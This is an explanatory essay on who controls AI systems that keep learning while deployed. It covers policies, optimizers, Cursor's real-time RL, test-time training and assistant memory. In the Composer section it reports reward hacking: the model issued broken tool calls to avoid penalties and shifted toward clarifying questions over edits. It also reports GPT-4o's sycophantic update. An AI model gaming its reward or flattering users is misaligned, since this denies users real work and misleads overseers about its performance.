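# Policy, optimizer and control in AI systems that keep learning while they act

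## Policy, optimizer and the question of control

In machine learning, a policy is the mapping from what a system currently observes and stores to what it does next, and an optimizer is the process that changes a policy so that it scores better on some signal. For most AI systems, a developer runs the optimizer for weeks or months, stops it, and then releases the resulting policy with its weights frozen (the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it responds). A continual learner is a system that keeps making persistent changes to its weights, or to a store of notes that shapes its behaviour, while people are using it, so its optimizer and policy run at the same time.

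There are two well-known answers to what controls a frozen system's behaviour, and either is usually adequate. It is much less clear which part, or combination of parts, controls the behaviour of a continual learner. This matters in practice because a safety test is run on a particular object, and the test is less useful if something else controls later behaviour.

### A help desk that learns from ratings

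Suppose an agent, a language model with access to an online shop's records, answers the shop's support tickets. The customer's ticket is the observation, the agent's reply is the action, and the customer's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, turned into a number, is the reward. The update rule is the exact procedure that turns this experience into changes to the agent's weights or memory, such as a formula for how much more likely a reply becomes after a thumbs-up. The optimizer is the running process that collects the ratings and applies the formula. If an engineer copies the agent at noon on Tuesday and holds the copy's weights and memory fixed, that copy is a snapshot. The combined system is the policy, optimizer and stored state running together.

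Airbnb has built a customer-support system that comes close to learning while it acts. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system offers two draft replies to a human support worker. The worker marks the better draft, says whether she used it, scores the retrieved documents and points out missing knowledge. The next round of training uses these judgments. In a pilot with 40 workers and more than 5,000 cases, the time needed to update the models fell from three months to weeks. Retrained models are still evaluated before they return to service, so the system runs a series of fixed policies, each for a short time.

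In the same pilot, the choice of training signal affected which scores improved. Training the reply model on the workers' preferences alone raised its helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered its score for citing the right documents from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team also used whether workers had adopted the replies, both scores rose above their starting values, to 0.718 for helpfulness and 0.137 for citation.

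### The two lines

For the frozen help desk one line is enough. Let t count the tickets, o stand for the observation, a for the action, θ for the weights and m for the memory:

aₜ ∼ π(· | oₜ, m; θ)

The policy π assigns a probability to every possible reply, given the ticket and the memory, and the system draws its reply according to those probabilities. Neither θ nor m has an index t, because neither changes from ticket to ticket.

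A learning help desk needs a second line, in which r is the reward and U the update rule:

aₜ ∼ π(· | oₜ, mₜ; θₜ)

(θₜ₊₁, mₜ₊₁) = U(θₜ, mₜ, oₜ, aₜ, rₜ)

The lines are coupled because the current weights and memory influence the reply, and the customer reacts to that reply. The reply and the reaction then influence the weights and memory the system will use to answer the next ticket.

Memory has its own symbol, m, in the notation because a system can learn without changing its weights. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, telling a typical chatbot that it did well has no effect on its weights, and what it seems to remember about a user is stored in a separate database that it can consult. So m can change even when a product's weights are frozen. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) surveys systems that go much further, using feedback to revise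 the instructions, memory and control logic around a model whose weights stay fixed. For simplicity, m can stand for all three.

Storing a record is not enough to count as learning, though. If the help desk agent keeps a log of old tickets but never uses it in later replies, it has learned nothing from the log. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a retained record only when it takes part in a cycle of updating and later use. If the agent writes itself a note that goodwill refunds please customers, and the note appears in its input when the next refund request arrives, the second line has run even though θ has not changed.

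The two-line form is close to a standard one. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) defines the policy by the model and its context, which consists of the prompt and memory. The survey expresses the next system as a function of the current system, the record of what it did and the feedback it received. This function can also rewrite the agent's tools and change how its components fit together.

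### One update by hand

A policy with two actions and a single adjustable number is enough to show the second line at work. A customer asks for a refund after the return window has closed. Action A grants it as a goodwill gesture. Action B explains the shop's rules. The adjustable number is a logit, z, which the logistic function converts into the probability p of choosing A:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

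At z = 0 this gives p = 0.5, so the agent is as likely to do one as the other.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of update rules of the kind now known as policy-gradient methods. For this small policy his rule is

Δz = α × r × (y − p)

where α is the step size, r the reward, and y equals 1 if the agent chose A and 0 if it chose B. The term in brackets is the slope, with respect to z, of the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action. Moving z along that slope makes the chosen action more likely, and the reward determines how far to move.

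Suppose the agent draws A, the customer gives a thumbs-up worth r = 1, and the step size is 0.5. Then

Δz = 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

The logit rises from 0 to 0.25, and the probability of A becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25)), or about 0.56. A second late request with the same outcome would add about 0.22 to the logit and bring the probability to roughly 0.62.

Suppose the first draw had instead produced the explanation, and the customer had given that a thumbs-up too. The step would have been 0.5 × 1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25, and the probability of A would have dropped to about 0.44. A customer who is equally happy with either reply therefore pushes the policy towards whichever one it happened to give, because the update doesn't take into account what the other reply would have earned.

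Over many draws such accidents cancel. If A earns r_A and B earns r_B, the average step is

α × p × (1 − p) × (r_A − r_B)

which is zero when the two rewards are equal and otherwise favours the better-paid action. It is also exactly α times the slope of the expected reward, a small case of the general theorem that Williams proves. But the theorem comes with an assumption that inputs and rewards follow stationary distributions, that is, that the mix of tickets and the way customers rate replies stay the same over time. A shop that becomes known for generous refunds will probably receive more requests for them. In live use the policy's earlier replies can change the tickets that it later learns from, and the guarantee no longer covers the case.

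### Two answers for a frozen system

Suppose the shop trains this agent for a month, until p reaches 0.9, then switches the optimizer off and deploys the snapshot. A customer asks for a late refund and gets one. What controlled that outcome?

One answer is the trained policy, because it produced the behaviour. The ticket and the snapshot fully determine the probability of each reply. If the shop deleted the training code and every rating it had collected, the agent would still grant nine in ten late refunds.

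The other answer is the optimizer, because it explains why the policy is as it is. The snapshot shows that p is 0.9, but explaining why it is 0.9 rather than 0.1 requires looking at the ratings and the rule that processed them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) illustrates the point with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because its designer searched for a way to do that, although the cap itself runs no search. A trained network might also run a search of its own, in which case the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a similar explanation, that training selects a cognitive pattern to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes its selection. On this account, the policy has the refund habit because granting refunds earned the ratings that strengthened the habit.

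The essay *Selection vs Control* argues that the word "optimization" covers two different concepts, selecting among options and controlling a process. A designer selects among possible bottle caps, while a thermostat controls a single room and must act on it as it is. In a frozen system, selection happens during training and control happens during use. A person who says "the optimizer is in control" can therefore usually agree with one who says "the policy is" once they have settled which period they mean.

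### When the second line keeps running

The learning case is the same for a single ticket. The reply at time t depends on oₜ, mₜ and θₜ, as in the first line, and nothing the optimizer does afterward can affect that reply.

The first answer is harder to defend over a month of tickets. "The trained policy" no longer names one object, since every update produces a new snapshot. The argument from deletion also fails, because if the shop switches the optimizer off on day 3, that changes the behaviour on day 30.

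The second answer is not much better. In the frozen case, the explanation ran in one direction, from optimizer to policy. Now, as the easy-going customer showed, U's inputs include the policy's own replies, so explaining the weights on day 30 requires mentioning what earlier snapshots did. Another difference is that in pre-release training the optimizer can try out a policy and discard it before any customer meets it, whereas a live optimizer gets only one run and works on replies that real customers have already received. In that respect it is more like the thermostat than the designer of the bottle cap.

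The combined system may be in control over long periods, but saying so can also avoid the question, because any behaviour comes from the whole system if the system is defined broadly enough. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define an agent as a function from its entire history to its next action, and they accept that this leaves no real distinction between an agent and a policy. A learning rule then becomes a way of switching between simpler base policies as experience comes in. The definition is mathematically sound, but it puts the help desk, its optimizer and all its past ratings inside one function, so we need the narrower sense of "policy" to ask which of them is in control.

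Their framework does help identify when an agent has stopped searching, which happens if, from some point on, it always behaves as a single base policy would, whatever code is still running. If the help desk's update rule runs after every ticket but never changes the system's behaviour, the frozen analysis still applies. The hard cases are those in which the update rule keeps affecting what the system does.

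### Three questions about one refund

Much of the confusion about control comes from treating three questions as one: what causes the behaviour now, what produced the disposition behind it, and what would correct the behaviour if it went wrong.

In a frozen system, the thing that produces a behavior, the process that instilled it and the people who correct it can all be separate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that reached users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It produced each flattering reply in response to a user's message, but it had acquired the disposition to flatter in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down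 clicks, and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Staff corrected the problem by editing the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message) late that Sunday. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The optimizer that had produced the disposition did not contribute to that repair, and more of the same feedback might well have made things worse. OpenAI released the model partly because the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it.

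On the learning help desk, the answers overlap. Suppose the agent again grants nine late refunds in ten, the customers are delighted, and the shop is losing money. The current snapshot causes today's refund, but the update rule, the ratings and the agent's own earlier refunds produced the habit. Unlike in the frozen case, the update rule is still running and could in principle correct the habit if it had a suitable reward signal. With customer ratings as the only reward, it will strengthen the habit. Restoring an old snapshot, which worked for GPT-4o, will not fix the problem for long. If the shop resets the agent to p = 0.5 but keeps the same rule and ratings, the first thumbs-up for a refund will raise p to 0.56 again.

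The shop could change the signal so that an auditor's penalty of −1 replaces the customer's rating whenever the agent grants a refund against the rules. The update rule would then make such refunds less likely, but slowly. At p = 0.9, one penalty changes the logit by 0.5 × (−1) × (1 − 0.9) = −0.05, which lowers the probability of granting the next late refund from 0.900 to about 0.895. Philosophers of action use "guidance" to mean keeping an action on course or standing ready to correct it, and by that standard the speed of correction matters. The update rule would need many more refunds to correct the agent, while a manager who can restore an older snapshot and change the signal on the same evening would correct it before the next customer writes in.

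## Four ways AI systems keep learning while in use

The help desk changes a weight after every ticket. Working systems run the update line at very different speeds, and most systems in use today leave the weights unchanged and rewrite a store of text instead. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort the methods by when learning happens, where the system keeps the result and how the update works. They note that earlier continual learning researchers rarely raised these questions because they assumed the answers: learning took place in a training stage before release, the weights held what the model learned, and the update followed gradients (slopes that show which small change to each weight would improve the score) on data from elsewhere.

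Assessing control also requires knowing what supplies the learning signal and whether separate code does the updating or the change comes from the model's own computation. Engineers can inspect, slow or switch off a separate updater without touching the policy, but they can't do the same for a change that happens simply because the policy runs.

### A coding model that trains on its users

Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Composer is the company's own model for that agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (dated March 2026 by the teaching site Daily Dose of Data Science), describes how Cursor trains the model on live use. Companies usually train coding models in simulations, where the model works on a copy of a software project. The Cursor team finds it fairly easy to simulate the computer but much harder to simulate the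 user. When the team trains on real sessions, it doesn't have to guess how the user would react.

One round takes about five hours and draws on billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The editor records how users respond to the current snapshot, which Cursor calls a checkpoint, and a data pipeline turns those responses into rewards. Training code then calculates a change to all the model's weights and applies it. Because an update can make the model worse in unexpected ways, Cursor runs the new snapshot through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench. If the results are good, Cursor releases the snapshot and starts collecting responses to it.

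The short rounds also let Cursor train each snapshot on users' responses to that same snapshot, or very nearly, which researchers call on-policy training. This matters because p in Williams's rule is the probability of a reply under the policy that gave it. If the shop applied Monday's ratings to Friday's policy, p would belong to a different policy from the one that customers rated. Even with on-policy training, the signal is noisy, and the team needs large batches to see any progress.

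A Composer user therefore works with a fixed policy for several hours at a time, and it is debatable whether this counts as learning in use. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes updates that improve the running system from pipelines that save its signals for later offline training. Cursor's loop has features of both. Its training code runs separately from the deployed model, but at full speed it could replace that model 33 times a week. An analysis that treats the policy as frozen is good enough for an afternoon with Composer but poor for a month.

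Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the company gives neither starting values nor margins of error. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor's rewards and penalties include kept edits and dissatisfied messages, so improvements on those two measures mostly confirm that the optimizer increased the reward it was optimizing for.

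### Two gaps in Composer's reward

Training on live use also strengthened reward hacking, in which the policy gets a better score without doing what the score's designers intended. Composer works partly through tool calls, which are commands that read a file or run a program. Cursor's data pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

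The help desk's formula shows how this can happen even though a broken call never earns anything. (The numbers here are invented.) Let A be a genuine attempt at a hard task, which succeeds one time in five, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. Its average reward is

r_A = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

Let B be a broken call. An example that the pipeline discards moves no weights, so it has the same effect as a reward of zero. With p = 0.5 and a step size of 0.5, the average step is

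0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.6 − 0) = −0.075

and the genuine attempt becomes less likely. On an easy task, where an attempt succeeds nine times in ten, r_A is 0.8 and the step is positive. The policy drifts towards broken calls only where it would probably have failed, which is the pattern Cursor found. The company's remedy was to count broken calls as negative examples. If r_B is −1, the average step on the hard task becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05, and the genuine attempt gains ground again.

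The other gap was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so code it didn't write could not lower its reward. Training therefore pushed it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A clarifying question is sometimes the right reply, but nothing in the reward reversed this incentive, and the team reports that editing rates would have dropped steeply without intervention. Staff caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function.

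Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and react when it isn't, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. As they acknowledge, this argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both of these cases it didn't. A broken tool call may well have annoyed the user, but the pipeline discarded the example, so the annoyance never affected the reward. The update rule had produced both habits and would have kept strengthening them if people had not rewritten the reward.

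Users currently respond to most of Composer's edits within an hour. Cursor expects its agents to work alone for longer stretches, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer, since users would be judging a finished piece of work. The policy would also do more between corrections.

### A model that trains on what it reads

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a language model that changes some of its weights while it reads a document, using the document as training data. This method, test-time training, does not need the user's reaction.

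Tandon and colleagues wanted to reduce the computation needed for long texts. Most language models are Transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens. With full attention, the model processes each new token using all the tokens before it, so long texts take a lot of computation. Tandon and colleagues limit attention to a window of about 8,000 tokens and use the weights to store information from earlier text.

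They explain the update with a deliberately crippled model that has no attention at all, only MLP layers (plain layers that transform each token separately). It predicts the next token from the current one and retains nothing else. Given the tokens x₁ and x₂ and asked for x₃, it has no trace of x₁. Test-time training supplies one. The model first predicts x₂ from x₁, an exercise whose answer is already on the page. Code then measures the error and changes the weights W to reduce it:

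ℓₜ(W) = CE(f(xₜ₋₁; W), xₜ)

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Here f is the network, and the cross-entropy CE is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The slope of that loss with respect to the weights is ∇ℓ, and η is the step size. When the network predicts x₃ from x₂, its weights hold some information about x₁.

Suppose again that there is a single logit, and that the model gives a probability of 0.2 to the word that comes next, for a loss of 1.61. With η = 0.5, one step raises the logit by 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4, which lifts the probability to 0.27 and lowers the loss to 1.30. The formula is the same as the help desk's, except that the reward is fixed at 1 and the actual next word replaces the chosen reply. Nobody has to rate the model's predictions, because the text contains the correct next word.

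The full model updates its weights once per batch of about 1,000 tokens, or 128 times over a text of 128,000 tokens. The attention window must be at least as long as a batch so that the model can still attend to tokens it has not yet used to update its weights. Only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks change. Updating the attention layers as well made training unstable, and updating more blocks takes more computation. Each changing block also has a second MLP that stays fixed to preserve what the model learned before release.

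The live updater is useful mainly because an earlier optimizer prepared the policy for it. Before release, the team treats each training text as if it were a test text, runs the updates on it, and then adjusts the starting weights W₀ so that the loss after updating is low. This requires gradients of gradients, because the updates are themselves gradient steps. In the crippled model, test-time updates were only slightly better than no updates when the starting weights came from ordinary training. With starting weights trained for test-time updates, the model did almost as well as one with full attention. An explanation of what the model does on page 200 of a document therefore has to mention both the live updater and the earlier optimizer.

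In tests on models with 3 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, the method kept the same advantage over full attention in prediction loss as texts grew to 128,000 tokens. Two faster alternatives, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind on long texts. At 128,000 tokens, the method ran 2.7 times as fast as full attention. On a smaller model, windowed attention alone had a loss of 2.827, and adding test-time training lowered it to 2.805. The difference is small but well above the 0.001 that the team treats as noise.

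When the model generates text, it also trains on that text. Each time its output fills a batch, the model takes a gradient step on that batch and continues with the new weights. The policy therefore produces some of the data it learns from. The next document starts from W₀ again.

It is harder to say whether outside code does this updating. The gradient step looks like a training procedure attached to the network, but Tandon and colleagues also derive their method from earlier designs in which each layer contains its own small model and takes a gradient step on it while processing a token. If the small model is linear, the result is DeltaNet, a known type of layer. An engineer reading the code for such a layer could fairly call the same arithmetic a training step or an ordinary part of running the network.

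### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Training a model to predict the next word rewards it for matching existing text, which helps little when the task is to find something that no text contains. Reinforcement learning can help with such tasks if the system can score its attempts. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) scores each answer by whether it matches the model's most common answer. Niu and colleagues describe it as combining learning with extra computation per question. For example, the model might answer an unsolved arithmetic problem 64 times. If 40 of the answers are 17, the training code treats 17 as correct and rewards those 40. This can make a model that is usually right more reliable, but if the most common answer is wrong, the update makes the mistake more common.

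Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, avoid that danger by choosing problems that a program can score. Their method, TTT-Discover, takes one problem, such as making a piece of code run faster, and trains the model on that problem alone. Each round goes through the same steps:

1. The method picks a starting point from a buffer of earlier solutions. It prefers those that have led to high scores, with a bonus for ones it has seldom tried.
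2. The model writes new candidate solutions from there.
3. A program scores them, and the method adds them to the buffer.
4. Training code updates the weights, and the next round begins.

This is the two-line form from the help desk almost exactly, with the buffer as m.

The goal differs from the help desk's, however. A shop wants good replies on average, while a research team needs one excellent solution and doesn't mind how bad the rest are. Suppose four attempts score 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. Reinforcement learning that compares each score with the average of 0.65 makes both 0.8 attempts more likely, along with the 0.9. TTT-Discover instead gives each attempt the weight

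w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR))

where R is the score, and then subtracts 1. With β = 20 the four results are about −1.00, −0.57, −0.57 and +2.15, so only the best attempt becomes more likely. The method adjusts β as it goes, because a large value early on makes training unstable, and it adds a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy.

The team ran this on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps of 512 attempts each. The training changed only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, and left the original ones fixed. A run cost about $500. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report these results on some of their problems:

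| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| TriMul, a graphics-chip program, on an A100 (lower is better) | 4,531 μs | none listed | 2,198 μs |
| TriMul on an H100 (lower is better) | 1,371 μs | none listed | 1,161 μs |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 39 (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
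| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | none listed | 0.71 |

The improvements vary widely in size. The program for the A100 chip takes less than half as long as the best human entry, while the lead in the programming contest is 65 points in more than half a million. The Erdős result changes only in the fifth decimal place, although in problems of this type a small numerical gain can rule out whole families of approaches. To separate the effect of learning from that of the number of attempts, the team also gave the frozen model the same 25,600 attempts. It also compared TTT-Discover with OpenEvolve, which keeps the weights frozen and improves the prompts, but that comparison isolates the effect of learning less well because OpenEvolve's long prompts cut many of its attempts short.

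The method returns the best solution from any round. The policy is only a means of finding that solution, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that there is no separate deployment phase in which it would have to behave well. One set of weights produced the best solution, but thousands of earlier attempts had shaped those weights, and they often started from a solution that an earlier set had produced.

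### Notes, retrieved episodes and vectors

The simplest persistent memory is a text file. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, reads a file called CLAUDE.md that holds standing instructions for a project, and skill files hold instructions for particular kinds of task. Either a person or the agent can write these files. If the agent misreads a section of code and adds a warning about it to CLAUDE.md, the next session starts with that warning in its input.

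Files can grow longer than a model can read at once, so many systems keep a bank of past experience and search it for entries that resemble the current task. Hou and colleagues trace how such retrieval has moved from read-only document collections to stores that the system also writes to, and how fixed sets of tools have grown into skill libraries that agents themselves expand. The search step partly controls the system's behavior, because it determines which past episodes reach the model's input.

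A third form replaces text with vectors, lists of numbers in the format that attention uses internally. Cartridges, proposed by Eyuboglu and colleagues in 2025, first generates practice conversations about a collection of documents. It then trains a compact set of vectors until the model's predictions with those vectors match its predictions with the full documents in view. When a user asks a question, the system places the vectors ahead of it. This training happens before deployment, so Cartridges is not itself continual learning, but an agent could compress its own past sessions in the same way. People could not check such a memory by reading it, as they can with a text file.

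### What commercial assistants remember

The widely used assistants mostly store text. In April 2024, OpenAI launched ChatGPT's first memory feature, which saved a fact when the user asked it to. In April 2025 it added a background process called Dreaming, which drew on past chats without being asked, and in June 2026 it replaced this with a more capable version. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the new version keeps a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. OpenAI's *Dreaming* presents the new version as a fix for memories that become outdated or turn out to be wrong. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore can become a note that the user went (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*).

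That rewriting makes Dreaming a kind of optimizer that changes text instead of weights. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8% with the new version, and its score for keeping memories current rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in a year. The new version still gets about a quarter of the time-sensitive cases wrong. Users also have some control. *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes a summary page where they can read what the system has gathered, and they can correct an entry or tell ChatGPT not to mention it again.

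Correcting one note may not be enough. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. According to OKdiario's *Qué sabe de ti tu asistente de IA*, a Spanish guide to assistants' memories, a user who wants to remove a fact completely has to remove it from all of them. Deleting a chat does not delete any saved memory that came from it. If the user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT can form new memories from old chats still in the history, much as the help desk would relearn its refund habit after a reset.

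Google's Gemini also builds a profile from past chats. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes a summary that paying users in the United States can edit line by line, with a dated history of the changes. Switching the feature off stops new memories but does not delete the old ones. OKdiario reports that Gemini retains information for at most 18 months.

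Some memory stores now cover far more than conversation. *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (Constantin, August 2026) describes Computer History, which records clicks, keystrokes and switches between apps on a Mac and keeps the resulting memory files there unencrypted. The always-on assistants of autumn 2026 also have wide access. OpenAI announced its version, dots, on September 29. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works across the apps a user connects. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* adds that dots run on GPT-6 Astra, carry context from ChatGPT to Slack and learn from the user's feedback. When a dot has no assigned task, it does research in the background, during which it can read from connected apps but cannot send messages or change anything.

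According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Plus subscribers worldwide could use dots by December 2. OpenAI promises that dots learn what matters to a user and get things done that user's way. A stored note about the user's preferences would produce the same behaviour, so the promise doesn't imply that feedback changes the weights of GPT-6 Astra. Meta's Muse and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot compete in the same market, and ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) groups all three as always-on assistants.

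### In-context learning as the comparison

A frozen model can also change its behaviour during a conversation. If the shop puts three solved refund cases ahead of a new ticket, the agent will tend to handle the new one the same way. This is called in-context learning, and it leaves the weights unchanged. The examples affect the reply because attention lets the model use them when it predicts each word.

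The crippled model from the test-time training experiment helps show how much in-context learning differs from a weight update. Full attention keeps x₁ in the model's working record of the text, whereas test-time training puts information about x₁ into the weights. On short sequences the two predicted the next token almost equally well, so it would be hard to tell from the predictions alone which method was used. Some researchers go further and claim that in-context learning is itself a hidden weight update. The practical difference is that an engineer can remove the updating code from the test-time training model and leave it working, while removing attention from the full-attention model would cripple it.

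Text memories also work through in-context learning. Once the system loads a stored note into the input, the note affects the reply in the same way as the three refund cases. The change lasts because the note is stored. Hou and colleagues use persistence to distinguish learning after release from the extra searching or sampling that a model might do on a single query. The distinction is less clear for very long tasks, since an agent that keeps months of work in its input could learn a lot before the session ends.

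### What is in use at the end of 2026

Persistent text memory and in-context learning are ordinary features of commercial assistants. Cursor uses online reinforcement learning on weights commercially, but the published test results are for Composer 1.5. The company has since released Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says Cursor built both on Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Test-time training is still a research method, but the code for TTT-Discover is public, and anyone can run it for a few hundred dollars on a problem that a program can score.

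No frontier laboratory appears to have shipped a product whose weights change automatically as people use it. Laboratories do train on user feedback, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed, but only between releases. One reason for caution is that further training can make a model lose earlier abilities. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which repeated fine-tuning eroded a model's knowledge and reasoning, and others in which training on a series of new tasks weakened its ability to follow instructions and its safety training. Some of the measured loss was recoverable, and on-policy training seems to cause less of it. Also, most conversations end without a clear sign of whether the model did well, so it is often uncertain what an automatic update should reinforce.

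The table splits test-time training into two rows because its two versions differ in almost every column.

| Case | What changes | Update rule | Source of the signal | How long the change lasts | What does the updating | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online reinforcement learning (Composer) | All the weights | Reinforcement learning on large batches, about every five hours | Users' responses | Until later updates overwrite it | Separate training code, with tests before release | Commercial |
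| Test-time training on incoming text (Tandon and colleagues) | MLP weights in the last quarter of the blocks | One gradient step per 1,000 tokens or so | The text, including the model's own output | Until the text ends | Gradient steps that run alongside the model | Research |
| Test-time training on one problem (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | Adapter weights and a buffer of attempts | Reinforcement learning weighted towards the best attempts | A program that scores solutions | For one run, after which only the best solution matters | Separate training code | Research |
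| Persistent memory (ChatGPT, Gemini) | Stored text, or vectors in some research systems | Adding, rewriting and deleting entries | Chats, files, connected apps and users' corrections | Across sessions, until a person or a later rewrite removes it | A background process, the agent or the user | Commercial for text |
| In-context learning | Only the material in the input | No separate rule | Instructions and examples in the input | Until the material leaves the input | The model's own computation | Commercial |

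## What it means to guide an action

Cursor's training code shaped the Composer model and will probably change it again within hours, but it does nothing to a user's work while the user is working with one checkpoint. Whether the code controls that work depends on what control requires, and philosophers of action disagree about this. Harry Frankfurt considers what could correct an action while it is under way, and Fred Dretske considers how the system came to respond as it does. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the mechanism behind the action belongs to the agent and would respond to reasons.

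These philosophers wrote mainly about people, animals and simple devices. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) and *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz 2016) later applied related ideas to learning machines. The applications in this section to the help desk, Composer and test-time training go beyond what any of these writers claim, and a defender of one of the accounts could reject them.

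None of the accounts, as applied here, requires a system to be conscious. The main dissenters are philosophers who think intentional action requires phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the agent. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung assumes that intentional action does not require it, but calls the assumption controversial and the question open.

### The coasting driver

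*The problem of action* (1988), which Frankfurt first published in 1978, concerns the difference between what a person does and what merely happens to him. According to causal theories, a movement is an action if it has the right kind of causes, such as a suitable desire and belief. Frankfurt accepts that actions have causes but denies that any particular kind of causal history is part of what makes them actions.

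*Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) uses a well-known case to show what causal theories of action leave out. A gunman fires at an enemy, and the shot wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. His intention led to her death, but it is hard to believe he killed her intentionally, because nobody can really control a herd of wild pigs.

For Frankfurt, a movement is an action if the agent guides it as it occurs. He calls behaviour purposive when some mechanism is ready to adjust its course against interference, and when the adjustment has a different explanation from the interference. The adjustment may never be necessary. A driver coasting downhill may be so satisfied with the car's speed and direction that he never touches the controls. He still guides the car, because he is prepared to intervene and could do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci calls this a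 passive form of control, and points out that defining action by control would be circular if controlling were itself something the agent did.

Some purposive movements are guided by something other than the agent. Carafa gives the example of a person's pupils widening when the light fades. Frankfurt counts spiders as agents, so on his view guidance doesn't require a high intellect. His view remains disputed. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds recent versions of it problematic and prefers Elizabeth Anscombe's approach, on which actions differ inherently from mere movements.

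A frozen policy can guide an action in Frankfurt's sense as long as it receives information about how the action is going. Suppose the help desk agent issues a refund and the payment system returns an error. The agent reads the error message, checks the account number and tries again, all without any change to its weights. The optimizer that trained the policy is no longer running and cannot intervene, so the policy, rather than the optimizer, guides the refund.

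### An optimizer that leaves the policy alone

A running optimizer is a harder case. Suppose the help desk has done well for weeks and the optimizer's updates have shrunk almost to nothing. The optimizer now seems to be in the same position as the driver, idle but ready to act if something goes wrong.

Unlike a driver, who can steer just as well after an hour on a straight road, the help desk's optimizer has less and less effect on the policy as the policy settles. At p = 0.99, a thumbs-up for a refund moves the logit by only 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.005. The step is small because the policy has almost stopped choosing anything else, and a refund that turned out badly would produce an equally small step in the other direction. If the shop then introduced the auditor's penalty for late refunds, explaining the rules earned 0, and every update were the average size, p would take nearly 220 late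 requests to fall to 0.5, compared with about 27 if it started at 0.9.

An optimizer can also be idle because it receives no information. When Cursor's pipeline discarded Composer's broken tool calls, the training code changed nothing in response to them. It wasn't guiding those calls, just as a driver with his eyes shut isn't guiding the car.

Frankfurt's requirement that the adjustment have its own explanation is a further obstacle. On a help desk that learns only from customers' ratings, those ratings explain both why the refund habit grew and every later update, so no independent signal counters the habit. The auditor's penalty would provide one, because it depends on the shop's rules instead of the customers' satisfaction.

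### Updates during an action and after it

Delay is a more basic problem. A customer rates a refund after receiving it, so the resulting update cannot correct that refund, whatever the rating. Frankfurt asks about movements as they occur, and by that standard the optimizer is more like an instructor who watches a recording of the drive and gives advice for the next one. (W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, described a similar arrangement as two feedback loops, one that acts on behaviour and another that changes the settings behind it.)

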